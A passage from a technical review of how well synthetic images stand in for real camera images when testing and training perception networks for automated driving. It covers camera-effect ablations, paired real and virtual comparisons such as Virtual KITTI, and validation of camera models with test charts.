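The frozen network's scores don't settle the matter either, because each dataset shows different streets. A low score can mean that the images are unrealistic or that the scenes are difficult. Wrenninge and Unger used Synscapes to look for weaknesses in a detector trained on KITTI. Its ability to detect pedestrians, which matters for emergency braking, dropped sharply at around 50 m, and a person 80 per cent hidden at 10 m was as hard to find as a fully visible one beyond 50 m. But the detector's AP also fell from 0.72 on KITTI to 0.40 on Synscapes, so some of its failures probably come from the images. Researchers would have to test the detector on real pedestrians at the same distances to find out whether the drop at 50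 m is one of them.

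## Experiments that change one aspect of realism at a time

Wrenninge and Unger's detector did worse on Synscapes than on KITTI, but the two datasets differed in both their streets and the look of their images, so it was unclear which difference caused the gap. An ablation avoids this problem by keeping the scene and its labels fixed, changing one property of the image, such as its noise, and measuring how much a perception model's results change.

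Researchers can change one aspect of realism at a time in the training images and train a separate copy of the network on each version. They can also make these changes in the test images and run one frozen network, trained on real photographs, on every version. In the second case, the most realistic version is the one on which the network's accuracy is closest to its accuracy on real photographs.

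### Camera effects added to training images

Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, added five faults of real cameras to clean synthetic images from Virtual KITTI and *Grand Theft Auto V*. They applied the faults in the order in which a camera produces them. First they imitated chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes a lens creates, by slightly enlarging the green channel and shifting the colour channels against each other. Then they blurred the image, changed its exposure, added sensor noise and shifted its overall colour.

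For exposure they used the formula

I = 255 / (1 + e^(−A·S)),

where I is the pixel's value, S the incoming light and A a contrast constant. They worked back from I to S, added or removed some light, and calculated a new I. Extra light multiplies the ratio I / (255 − I) by a fixed factor. If the factor is 3, grey values of 230 and 250, perhaps a white van against a bright sky, become 246 and 253. The difference has shrunk from 20 levels to 7, and a detector has less to go on.

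Carlson and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, on 2,975 images from each set plus one altered copy of each image. They measured AP for cars on 1,480 KITTI photographs held out of training, then repeated the experiment with real training images. The table gives the AP without any added effect, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the change from each effect.

| Effect added | Virtual KITTI | *Grand Theft Auto V* | Cityscapes (real) | KITTI (real) |
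|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 46.8 | 62.7 | 79.1 |
| Chromatic aberration | +6.5 | +2.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Blur | +5.1 | +2.3 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Exposure | +2.8 | +1.1 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Noise | +4.0 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| Colour shift | +4.0 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| All five | +7.3 | +4.4 | +2.2 | +2.8 |

Each of the five effects helped with both synthetic sets, but the gains overlap. On Virtual KITTI the separate gains add up to 22 points, while all five effects together gave 7, and chromatic aberration alone gave almost as much. The ranking of the effects therefore means little. Much of the benefit may come from disturbing the clean images in any camera-like way. The gains were smaller with real training images. Colour helped most with Cityscapes, which Carlson and colleagues attribute to its distinct and rather uniform colour cast.

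Some of the gain may also come from longer training, as with Özeren and Bhowmick's mixtures, because the altered copies doubled the number of training steps. The extra steps are unlikely to explain all of it, since on the full Virtual KITTI set of 21,000 images the five camera effects raised AP by 4.3 points, while adding randomly rotated, scaled and cropped copies lowered it by 3.1. Carlson and colleagues also chose the strength of each effect by trying increasingly wide ranges and keeping those that gave the best detection, which favours their method.

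### One camera's images and another camera's network

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, tested how well a car detector trained on images from one camera works on images from another. They trained Mask R-CNN from scratch on 3,000 images from each of several datasets and tested it on the others. Repeated runs agreed to within about 0.01 AP. On KITTI, a network trained on BDD100K scored 0.67 and one trained on Cityscapes scored 0.65. Training on ISETAuto, their own ray-traced synthetic set, gave 0.62, compared with 0.39 for Synscapes and 0.31 for SYNTHIA. On BDD100K, the ISETAuto network (0.47) outscored the Cityscapes one (0.42). By this measure, the gap between their simulated camera and a real one was about as large as the gap between two real cameras.

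To find out which camera property causes such gaps, Liu and colleagues passed the same synthetic scenes through simulated sensors that differed in one setting, then trained and tested networks on every combination. The colour filters made almost no difference. Networks trained on monochrome, red-green-blue or red-clear sensors all scored between 0.787 and 0.795 on one another's images.

Networks scored lower when the training and test images had different numbers of brightness levels. An 8-bit sensor records 256 levels and a 10-bit sensor 1,024. On monochrome images, a network scored 0.79 at either bit depth when the training and test images matched. A network trained on 8-bit images scored 0.62 on 10-bit ones, and one trained on 10-bit images scored 0.72 on 8-bit ones. With raw colour images, a network trained on 10-bit images dropped from 0.79 to 0.21 when tested on 8-bit ones. However,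 even a network trained on the 8-bit raw images reached only 0.38 on them. Demosaicing those images raised its score to 0.80.

Gamma correction, which brightens dark tones by raising each pixel value to a power, showed the same pattern. Networks did about equally well across a range of exponents, but transferred poorly when the training and testing exponents differed by more than 0.1. A developer who tests a frozen network on images with the wrong tone curve could therefore see it miss cars that it would find on the road.

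Exposure control had a different effect. When the simulated camera set its exposure by the brightest part of the scene, usually the sky, detection dropped to about 0.70, whichever exposure method the training images had used. With exposure set for the road ahead, it was 0.77 to 0.79. The images exposed for the brightest part had lost information, and training on similar images didn't help.

All these figures are for cars. Liu and colleagues left out pedestrians because their models of people were less convincing, so the study gives no direct evidence for pedestrian emergency braking.

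### Changing the simulator under a frozen network

Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Synthetic image generation for robot simulation*, again used their cone laboratory and its simulated copy. They made one change to the simulation at a time: replacing the 20 ceiling lights with one, removing the cones' reflections from the floor, cutting the rays per pixel from four to one, swapping the lens model, adding noise or demosaicing, and changing colour and brightness.

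The "contextualized performance difference" compares a network's accuracy on two sets of images, using small regions with closely matching labels. It accounts for both the average accuracy and its spread, and is zero when the two sets give the same results. The images do not need to be paired, but they must contain regions with similar content.

Lens distortion mattered most for a YOLOv5 detector trained on real photographs of the cones. Replacing the fitted distortion with a pinhole camera made the simulation far less realistic. The single light was slightly more realistic than the 20 lights meant to copy the real room. Removing the colour correction had little effect on this frozen detector, but a detector trained on the perfectly white-balanced images did very badly on real ones.

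They repeated the experiment on city streets, with a segmentation network and the GTA5 images. Shifting the colour balance of the game images towards that of Cityscapes made them better for testing, because the accuracy of a frozen Cityscapes network on them came closer to its accuracy on real photographs. Matching the brightness as well brought no further improvement. However, networks trained on the adjusted images transferred less well than one trained on the original game images, probably because making the colours more alike left less variety to learn from.

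EPE-GAN, a learned image-translation model, gave the most realistic results for both the cones and the streets, and no single change came close to it. The number of rays per pixel mattered as little as noise and demosaicing, but this may not hold for distant pedestrians, because a cone on a laboratory floor may stay visible after changes that would hide a person 31 pixels tall. The added noise also had a standard deviation of only about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, and the researchers had shrunk the city images beforehand, which removes fine detail.

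### Tuning a sensor simulation by its effect on the network

An optimiser can set the camera effects instead of a person. Hagn's (2024) Kiel dissertation, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, describes a sensor simulation that adds blur, colour fringes and noise to rendered street scenes. It then turns roughly the top 2 per cent of the brightness range white and applies gamma correction. This removes detail from the sky and adds contrast to the darker parts of the picture, where pedestrians usually stand.

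Hagn tuned these effects with a discrepancy measure based on mIoU per image. Two segmentation networks, one trained on Cityscapes and one on the synthetic images, are scored on each Cityscapes validation image. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the effort needed to turn one network's distribution of scores into the other's. In its simplest form it is the average difference between the sorted scores. If the real-trained network scores 80, 70 and 60 on three images and the synthetic-trained one scores 70, 50 and 45, the differences are 10, 20 and 15 and the distance is 15. Unlike a single average, the measure reflects how the networks do on easy and hard images separately. Hagn trained several networks from different random starts on the same images and found no significant difference between their distributions, so the shape of the distribution seems to depend on the training data.

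The optimiser began with settings that Hagn estimated from real images and adjusted them until the distance stopped shrinking. This raised mIoU on Cityscapes by about 7 per cent. But the procedure needs labelled real photographs, and Hagn reported the gain on the same dataset that had guided the tuning. Testing on a dataset from another camera would show how much of the gain is specific to Cityscapes.

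### Properties of the pedestrian

In the same dissertation, Hagn studied scene content by running a pedestrian detector on synthetic streets and recording each person's position, size, distance, number of visible pixels, hidden share and contrast with the background. The detector missed fewer people as the number of visible pixels rose, and more as the hidden share grew. Misses also fell with higher contrast, though less regularly. These are correlations, and the factors vary together, since people who are far away also appear smaller and are more often hidden.

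In a controlled test, a pedestrian stood on the road with arms spread, and only the object in front of them changed. The detector found the upper body behind all three objects, but its boxes left out the arms. A segmentation network also found the person each time, but it labelled the road under their feet as pavement because its training images showed pedestrians almost only on pavements. This error comes from the content gap, so more realistic light or noise would not have corrected it.

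Hagn then looked for synthetic pedestrians that detectors trained on real images miss for no visible reason. He trained a small classifier to predict from a pedestrian's size, occlusion and contrast whether they should be detectable. If the classifier predicted that a pedestrian was detectable but the detector missed them, Hagn counted this as a gap in the detector's training data. He found 23 such cases for a detector trained on CityPersons, the pedestrian version of Cityscapes, and 15 for one trained on the more varied EuroCity Persons. The missed pedestrians included a man in traditional Arab clothing, kneeling women and a sitting child.

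The conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The classifier learned from a detector trained on synthetic images, whereas the detectors being tested were trained on real ones. A badly modelled jacket or knee could also cause the same missed detections. Photographs of real people in the same poses and clothes would settle the question.

The variety of people in the training images also mattered. Adding more images with the same few people helped little. A network trained on his own synthetic dataset, with its full range of person models, scored less than 1 per cent below a Cityscapes-trained one for the class "person".

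### Light and materials with newer detectors

The detectors in the older studies date from 2015 to 2020, and newer ones might be less sensitive. *The Power of Light* (2026), from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, trained YOLOv12 on 18 synthetic sets of industrial parts, with about 4,600 images each. The detector had already been trained on COCO, a large collection of real photographs. The test used 167 real images of the parts and 140 of empty backgrounds.

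The scores ranged from 35.7 to 75.8. The worst set showed the parts under a strong ceiling lamp, with the camera looking down along the light, so glare erased their surface detail. In the best set the lamp was just as strong, but the camera looked from the side and a complete virtual factory reflected light onto the parts. The real photographs had medium lighting, so the best training light was not the closest match to them. The factory also filled the background, which may explain part of the gain. Another comparison added only a white floor, outside the camera's view, that reflected light upwards. The floor raised the score by 5.1 points in dim light and lowered it by 1.0 in strong light.

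So a recent detector can still react strongly to lighting, but the team had switched off the usual random changes to training images, and those changes would probably have reduced the differences. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), also on industrial parts, adds properties one after another, then removes them one at a time from the best version. Letting the parts fall and settle under simulated physics helped more than two kinds of lighting variation did together. The real camera's geometry and randomised materials helped further. The paper treats these as contributions within one setup, since a property may help only when another is present.

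*REAP* (2026) reports an experiment on automated parking that was meant to vary only the renderer. A perception model trained on Gaussian-splatting images gave accurate output on the real car, while models trained with lower-fidelity rendering did noticeably worse. The Gaussian-splatting and triangle-mesh renderers used the same recordings, but CARLA used its own garage-like scenes, so its result reflects differences in scene content as well as rendering.

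### Which properties mattered more than once

Colour and the mapping from light to pixel values come up most often in these experiments. Colour shifts helped Carlson's detectors on all four training sets, Liu's networks failed when bit depth or gamma changed, and white balance altered the results for both cones and streets. Varied colours help in training images, but test images for a frozen network need to match the colours of its own camera.

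Image geometry may well matter too, although fewer studies have varied it. The pinhole lens worsened results the most in the cone laboratory, and the correct camera geometry helped with industrial parts. Lens distortion is easy to measure and copy, so a test developer has no good reason to omit it.

The evidence on noise is mixed. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, 2025) applied four lens openings and four noise levels to the same 41,000 synthetic road images, then trained five YOLOv8 networks on each of the 16 combinations to find traffic signs and lights. Noise had little effect up to a camera gain of 40 decibels, a hundredfold amplification, but at 48 decibels detection was clearly worse for every opening. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of noise, which gave it a chance to adapt.

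Hagn tested frozen segmentation networks on images with added noise. Networks trained on Cityscapes and on his synthetic images improved slightly with a little noise and got worse with more, while one trained on A2D2 got worse from the start. He suspects the networks responded differently because their training images contained different amounts of noise. Cameras raise their gain at night, which makes noise more visible, so a developer preparing a night test would have to check the noise for the particular network and camera.

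The effect of blur also depends on the data. Blur helped Carlson's synthetic images and slightly harmed the Cityscapes ones. In the General Motors study, a plus-shaped lens opening gave sharper images than a round one by the standard optical measure, but no opening gave significantly better detection. However, only about 1 per cent of the objects were 23 pixels wide or smaller, so the study's evidence is weakest for small objects, where sharpness should matter most.

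### Looking real to a person and being equivalent for a model

Several of these experiments show that an image that looks realistic to people is not always good enough for a perception model. Frames from *Grand Theft Auto V* look more realistic than those from Virtual KITTI, but a detector trained on 21,000 game frames scored 49.8 on KITTI, while one trained on 21,000 Virtual KITTI images scored 58.3, probably because Virtual KITTI copies KITTI's streets. Hagn's simulation made training images more useful by adding fringes and a washed-out sky, which a photographer would regard as faults. Liu's networks, unlike people, did not recognise cars at every gamma setting.

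Some obvious differences between synthetic and real images have little effect on a network's results. Missing floor reflections in the cone images barely changed the detector's results. Cars were as easy to detect in monochrome as in colour, although this could not hold for traffic lights.

The same images can also suit one task and not another. In *NeuralSRender* (2026), a video generator redrew CARLA scenes, and the researchers trained models on the results without any real images. They used YOLOv8 to detect objects in the real dataset nuImages and SegFormer to label Cityscapes:

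| Training images from the same CARLA scenes | Detection (AP) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original renderings | 16.7 | 32.4 |
| Redrawn from depth alone | 14.7 | 37.4 |
| Redrawn with the full method | 19.4 | 40.8 |

Redrawing the images from depth alone improved segmentation by 5 points but made detection worse, so no single judgment of their realism would have been right for both tasks. Practitioners from several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) also judged simulation by its purpose. A simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception.

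Equivalence for testing also requires more than an equal average score. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 real pedestrians and 80 of their 100 synthetic copies. If it misses no person in both sets, the two tests agree on only 60 people. Elmquist and colleagues matched regions with similar content, which can't reveal such disagreements because the regions show different objects.

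## Comparing real and synthetic images of the same scene

Paired real and synthetic images show the same scene from the same viewpoint, with the same pedestrian at the same distance behind the same car. If a frozen detector finds the person in the photograph but misses them in the synthetic copy, the cause must be the copy's appearance or a mistake in building it, since the scene is equally difficult in both. With two unrelated datasets, a developer can't tell whether a detector does worse on the synthetic images because they look wrong or because their scenes are harder. Pairs also let a developer check whether the detector makes the same mistakes on both versions, which averages can't show.

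### Equal miss rates, different misses

Suppose a developer has photographs of 200 street scenes, each with one pedestrian, and a synthetic copy of every scene. The developer runs the same frozen detector on all 400 images. It misses 20 pedestrians in the photographs and 20 in the copies, so the miss rate is 10 per cent both times and the simulation looks perfect. But only 8 scenes appear in both lists of misses:

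| | Found in the copy | Missed in the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the photograph | 168 | 12 | 180 |
| Missed in the photograph | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The simulation reproduces 8 of the 20 real failures, or 40 per cent, and misses the other 12, which are cases of false confidence. It also produces 12 false alarms, so 60 per cent of the simulated failures an engineer would investigate don't occur on the road. The averages match because there are as many false alarms as cases of false confidence.

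The share of scenes where the real and synthetic images give the same verdict is a better measure, but it can also mislead. Here it is (168 + 8) / 200, or 88 per cent. If the 20 misses in the synthetic images had fallen on random scenes, about 2 would have coincided with misses in the real images, and the verdicts would still have agreed in 82 per cent of scenes. Agreement is high in both cases because most pedestrians are easy to find.

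The two kinds of error may also have different causes. For example, the 12 hidden failures might be people in dark coats at dusk, and the 12 false alarms might be people in front of a badly modelled hedge. Improving the hedge model would then do nothing to reduce the hidden failures.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compares real and synthetic images for a model that describes the inside of a car. The researchers started with rendered scenes and rebuilt some of them in a real vehicle, the reverse of most paired studies. This gave 53 pairs, and three people checked that each real scene matched its rendering. Because the model's answers varied from run to run, the researchers ran it three times on each image and took the majority answer. Its real and synthetic results agreed for 89 per cent of the features, and the researchers concluded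 that simulation can serve as a reliable proxy in early validation. The 89 per cent alone doesn't establish this, because a model that was right 94 per cent of the time on both kinds of image would show about the same agreement even if its errors on the two were unrelated.

### Virtual KITTI and its copies of real drives

The best-known driving pairs are in Virtual KITTI, the dataset that Carlson's detectors were trained on. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, built it from five KITTI videos, which show a crowded city street, a road leading to a busy junction, a junction seen from an almost stationary car, a forest road with difficult shadows, and a motorway. KITTI's annotators had recorded where each car was, and the recording vehicle had logged its own position. Gaidon and colleagues used these positions to place virtual cars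 and a virtual camera in the Unity game engine. They added trees, buildings and side roads by hand and adjusted the sun until brightness and shadows resembled the video. Each virtual world took about one person-day to build. They left out pedestrians, which are harder to animate.

They then took a car detector trained on real images, ran it on both versions, and used two tracking programs to link its detections into tracks. Their main score, tracking accuracy, starts at 100 per cent and falls with every missed car, false detection and mix-up between cars. One tracker scored 81.7 on the real videos and 82.2 on the copies, and the other scored 85.9 and 86.0.

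Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, re-rendered the same scenes with better lighting and materials, then repeated the test with a newer detector. The table gives the results for the tracker that both studies used. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of cars in the images that the detector finds.

| Average over five videos (per cent) | 2016, real | 2016, copies | 2020, real | 2020, copies |
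|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | 81.7 | 82.2 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Precision | 96.2 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Recall | 88.1 | 86.7 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| Cars tracked for at least 80 per cent of the time | 73.9 | 63.9 | 91.7 | 79.7 |

The detector made fewer false detections in the copies but missed more cars, and these differences roughly cancelled out in the overall score. The tracker also followed fewer of the virtual cars for most of their time in view. Gaidon and colleagues mainly blame KITTI's labels, because human annotators treated heavily hidden cars inconsistently while the software applied one rule to all.

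The close match in accuracy is also partly a result of the method. Gaidon and colleagues searched for tracker settings separately for each pair of videos, favouring those that gave high accuracy on both videos and little difference between them. Cabon and colleagues claim only that, for every pair, some settings give high and similar scores. Their real videos scored 90.1 with the settings chosen for the old synthetic copies and 91.5 with those chosen for the new ones. On the real forest road, the tracker followed 47 per cent of cars for most of the time with one choice of settings and 88 per cent with the other. A developer has to test the settings that will run in the car, so scores tuned to agree are weak evidence that a simulated test would give the right result.

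Without such tuning, the copies did less well. Cabon and colleagues tested a pretrained network that estimates distance from a single camera. On the road with the busy junction, its average relative error was 10.8 per cent in the real video, 15.7 per cent in the old copy and 22.6 per cent in the new one. For this network, the better graphics had made the copy less like the real video. On the crowded street the errors were much closer, at 18.7, 19.8 and 20.1 per cent.

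Cabon and colleagues also trained detectors on each set of copies and on the real originals, then tested them on other real videos. Tracking accuracy was 60.6 after training on the old copies, 71.5 on the new ones and 83.9 on the originals. In the tuned comparison, both sets of copies had matched the real videos to within 0.3 points.

Virtual KITTI also simulates each drive in fog, rain and different light, but KITTI has no real footage of the same drives in those conditions. Simulated rain lowered tracking accuracy by 29.8 points in the dataset's old version and by 16.5 points in the new one. Only footage of the same streets in real rain could show which drop is more realistic.

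### An off-the-shelf detector on the same drives

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues used Virtual KITTI 2 without adjusting anything to make the scores agree. They took a small and a large YOLOv8 detector, both trained on COCO photographs, and calculated AP for cars, trucks and buses in every frame. They required an overlap of only 0.25 because they cared more about finding a vehicle than about drawing a precise box.

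| Scene | Small detector, real | Small detector, copy | Large detector, real | Large detector, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded street | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Road and busy junction | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Junction, almost stationary car | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Motorway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Each detector had the same easiest and hardest scenes in the copies as in the real images. The middle of the ranking changed, and the junction with the almost stationary car ranked fourth in the real images but second in the copies.

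Fokkinga and colleagues tested the differences with both an unpaired and a paired t-test. The unpaired test compares the two averages and treats the variation between frames as noise. Because frames vary a lot in difficulty, this noise can hide a small but steady difference. The paired test first subtracts the synthetic copy's score from the real image's score for each frame, which removes the difficulty they share. The unpaired test found significant differences in five of the ten comparisons and the paired test in eight. For the large detector on the forest road (0.86 against 0.88), the p-value was 0.145 with the unpaired test and below 0.001 with the paired test.

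A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. On the road with the busy junction, the large detector averaged 0.50 on both versions, yet the difference was significant in the paired test. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the 837 motorway frames provide much less independent evidence than 837 separate scenes would, and the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

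Frame-by-frame pairing also helped the researchers trace many of the differences to the labels. On the crowded street, the real frames had 2,898 labelled vehicles and the copies 5,327. The large detector missed 12 per cent of the labelled vehicles in the real frames and 32 per cent in the copies, but it made 3,028 false detections in the real frames and only 913 in the copies. Finding a partly hidden real car that no annotator had marked counted as a false detection, and overlooking a barely visible virtual car that the software had labelled counted as a miss. Fokkinga and colleagues had removed synthetic boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high, but the two sets of labels still differed.

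The synthetic copies also contain mistakes, so many of their differences from the real images are not caused by the renderer. On the forest road, both versions have 1,413 labels, yet the large detector made 2,503 detections in the real frames and 1,591 in the copies, partly because many real cars have no copy. In one frame the researchers counted at least five real cars and three virtual ones. They also found that the virtual camera seems to point slightly too high.

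### One junction by day, at night and in the rain

KITTI's drives were recorded in daytime, so they could not be used to test whether a simulation reproduces the effect of bad conditions. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore recorded a junction in Eindhoven from a fixed position in dry and rainy weather, both by day and at night, and labelled 60 frames for each of the four conditions. They rebuilt the junction in Unity from aerial images and public 3D building models, matched the lighting and the wet ground, and generated 1,000 frames for each condition. They placed vehicles at random along the lanes, so the real and synthetic images share a location and camera position, but individual frames do not correspond.

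| Condition | Real, small detector | Real, large detector | Synthetic, small detector | Synthetic, large detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

The other rows suggest that the closeness of the large detector's scores on a rainy night, 0.61 and 0.59, is a coincidence. On the real frames, darkness lowered its score by 0.03 and rain at night lowered it by another 0.15. On the synthetic frames, darkness lowered the score by 0.17 and rain then raised it by 0.03. A developer relying on the synthetic frames would conclude that darkness was the problem and rain was harmless, whereas the real frames suggest the problem was the combination of the two.

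Some of the gap arises because the detectors often missed the synthetic trucks or mistook them for cars, which lowered the AP averaged over vehicle classes. Scores for cars alone were closer, but most still differed significantly. The scores on real images are also somewhat uncertain, because each condition had only 60 real frames, all from a single 15-minute video.

### A test hall and its copy

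On a proving ground, researchers can arrange a real scene so that it is easy to copy in simulation. In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) staged one traffic scenario this way and reproduced it in two simulation programs, by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They ran a series-produced detector on the real and simulated video and compared its scores. Because the scenario stayed the same, they could measure the gap between simulation and reality separately for each condition and each program.

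The same laboratory in Ingolstadt ran a similar test of free-space detection, in which a network marks the part of the image where the car could drive. For *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Reway, Drechsler and colleagues parked a test car in an indoor hall with a dummy cyclist and bicycle in front of it and a soft target car in the oncoming lane. They set the light to 470 lux for day and 13 lux for night, and filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to 20 m. They then rebuilt the scene in the simulation program CarMaker, with a virtual camera at the measured position and angle of the real one.

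Reway and colleagues scored the network by the share of truly free pixels that it marked as free. The score on simulated images differed from the score on real ones by 5.9 per cent during the day, 8.6 per cent at night and 335 per cent in fog. They concluded that simulation can be good enough for day and night but not for fog.

The images show errors that these percentages barely reflect. By day, the network distinguished the real cyclist from the bicycle, but in the simulation it missed the cyclist and detected a nonexistent vehicle on the kerb. In the simulated night, it did not detect the cyclist at all. A cyclist covers few pixels, so missing one barely changes a score based on area, even though emergency braking depends on detecting the cyclist. The night scene was also fairly bright, at 13 lux, which is 65 times the maximum that the US braking test allows in the dark.

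The 335 per cent error for fog is hard to interpret. If the error is measured against the real result, the simulated score must have been more than four times the real one, so the simulated fog was far too easy for the network. But Reway and colleagues explain the error by simulated frames in which the network found no free space, which would make the fog too hard.

Fog aside, there is evidence that simulation can underestimate how well perception works. In later work, Reway repeated proving-ground drives in the laboratory, either feeding rendered images straight into the system or stimulating the real sensors over the air. The perception results were mostly worse in simulation than on the proving ground, and the gap was smaller when the real sensors were part of the setup. Reway concluded that daytime tests could move to simulation but that tests in bad weather still need better models.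 Even when perception results are worse in simulation on average, simulation can still miss individual failures, as the 200 scenes illustrate. Researchers can check such cases with the public recordings described in *EURONCAP Scenarios*, which contain eight proving-ground scenarios and laboratory versions made in both ways on the same hardware.

### Checking the virtual camera with test charts

In the hall experiment, the virtual camera, the fog model and the 3D cyclist could each have caused the errors. *Validating Camera Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Vision Systems* (Ulreich, Funk Drechsler and colleagues, 2026) examined the camera by itself. Laboratories measure real cameras by photographing charts with known patterns and grey steps, and a simulated camera can capture a virtual copy of the same chart. The method is based on two international standards, ISO 12233, which covers how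 well a camera resolves fine detail, and ISO 14524, which covers the opto-electronic conversion function, the curve that relates the light reaching the camera to its pixel values.

Detail can be measured with the Michelson contrast, (I_max − I_min) / (I_max + I_min), where I_max and I_min are the brightest and darkest values in a striped pattern. If the real stripes have values of 200 and 50, the contrast is 0.6. A lens that blurs them to 150 and 100 reduces it to 0.2. A renderer without any blur keeps the full contrast until the stripes are as thin as a pixel, so a distant pedestrian stands out more clearly than in the real camera's image.

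ISO 12233 also offers the slanted-edge method, in which the camera photographs a straight border between a dark and a light area, tilted slightly against the pixel grid. Each row of pixels crosses the border at a slightly different point, so combining the rows gives a finer profile of the edge than any single row could. Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, used the method on synthetic wide-angle images with simulated lens effects added, and measured how sharpness changed between the centre and the edge of the picture, a variation that one blur setting for the whole image would not reproduce.

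Ulreich and colleagues applied their checks to CARLA's default camera model, then built a new one to fit their real camera. They report that the new model was 112.73 per cent better by Michelson contrast and 85.16 per cent better by the conversion curves. These percentages do not show how much the simulated and real cameras still differ. An error can't shrink by more than 100 per cent, so the first figure must measure something other than a reduction in error.

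Their test with a pedestrian is easier to interpret. They made a geometrically precise virtual copy of a driving scene and ran a detection network on images of the pedestrian dummy used in Euro NCAP's crash-avoidance tests, at distances from 5 to 100 m. The network was more confident with CARLA's default camera than with the improved model or the real camera. This error can make a driver assistance system seem safer than it is. Suppose the network needs a confidence of 0.5 to report a person. If it reaches 0.7 at 60 m in the simulation but only 0.4 with the real camera, the simulated car would start to brake at a distance where the real one has not yet reported the person.

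Charts need no labelled traffic scenes, so a developer can repeat these checks whenever the camera changes. They test only the camera model, though, so a simulation could pass them and still contain unconvincing 3D models of people. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reducing one discrepancy does not establish that simulated and physical tests lead to the same conclusion.

### Comparing similar objects when exact pairs are missing

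Exact pairs are hard to get outside a laboratory. The contextualised comparison that Elmquist used for the cones and the city streets is meant for this situation. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, set it out as follows:

1. Take one labelled object, such as a cone in a real image, and cut out a square patch around it. Their patches were 120 by 120 pixels.
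2. Compare the labels in this patch with the labels around every other object in the real and the synthetic set. The similarity is the intersection over union of the labelled areas, and a patch counts as similar from 0.8 upwards.
3. Collect the detector's scores for all the similar real objects and all the similar synthetic ones. The score is the overlap between the detector's box and the true box.
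4. Calculate the earth mover's distance between the two groups of scores, the measure that Hagn later used for tuning.
5. Repeat this for every object and average the distances.

The method also gives an overlap fraction, the share of real objects with at least one similar synthetic object. If it is low, the distance covers only a small part of what the detector will encounter. Elmquist and colleagues compared real images of cones in their laboratory with simulated images that recreated the cones' positions and the vehicle's path. Even then, only about 50 per cent of the cones had a match in the other set, compared with about 60 per cent between two sets of real images. Less than 20 per cent of the green cones had a match between the laboratory and a simulated hallway. Their illustrations suggest that unmatched cones are often in crowded or complicated arrangements, so the comparison may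 leave out the hardest cases.

The detector trained on real images scored almost the same in the real and the simulated laboratory. A detector trained on simulated images did much worse on the real ones.

Elmquist and colleagues prefer their method even to comparing exactly paired images, because detectors react strongly to tiny changes. They rendered the same simulated drive several times, randomly shifting the camera by about a degree and a centimetre. Image-by-image comparison showed larger differences in performance between the runs than their method did, although the simulator was the same each time. Differences between paired images can therefore come from imperfect alignment rather than a lack of realism.

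However, grouping similar objects loses the information in the table of 200 scenes. A similarity rule based on labelled areas also ignores light, clothing and background, so a person in a dark coat at dusk and one in a yellow jacket at noon would count as similar if they had the same position and size. Pedestrians vary far more in these respects than cones in one laboratory.

The developer can keep the paired comparison by measuring how much disagreement misalignment alone can cause. In the example of 200 scenes, the developer could photograph every scene twice, moments apart. If the two sets of photographs shared only 12 of their 20 misses, a synthetic set that shared 8 would look much better than if the photographs had shared 19.

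### Small scenes, imperfect copies and the need for real data

The paired studies cover very little traffic. Virtual KITTI's five drives have 2,116 frames, mostly from sunny weather in and around one city. The Eindhoven study used one junction, and the Ingolstadt study of free space used one arrangement in a hall. Staged scenes are also tidier than streets, because researchers can only copy what someone has measured. Nearly all the agreement found so far is for cars in daylight, but emergency braking also has to work for children at night.

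Newer virtual copies are larger. *DrivIng* (2026) recreates a recorded route in an area of 6 by 4 km in CARLA and replays the traffic frame by frame, so that every real camera image has a synthetic counterpart. It replaces each real road user with the closest match in class and size from its vehicle library, which can change the colour and shape. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reduces such differences with Gaussian splatting. Over 3,144 views of a recorded drive, the splatted images had a perceptual difference from the recording of 0.488, compared with 0.757 for CARLA's own images, where zero means no difference. These scores do not measure whether a detector would make the same mistakes on real and synthetic images. Even if its detections were identical, the detector may have relied on different parts of the two images.

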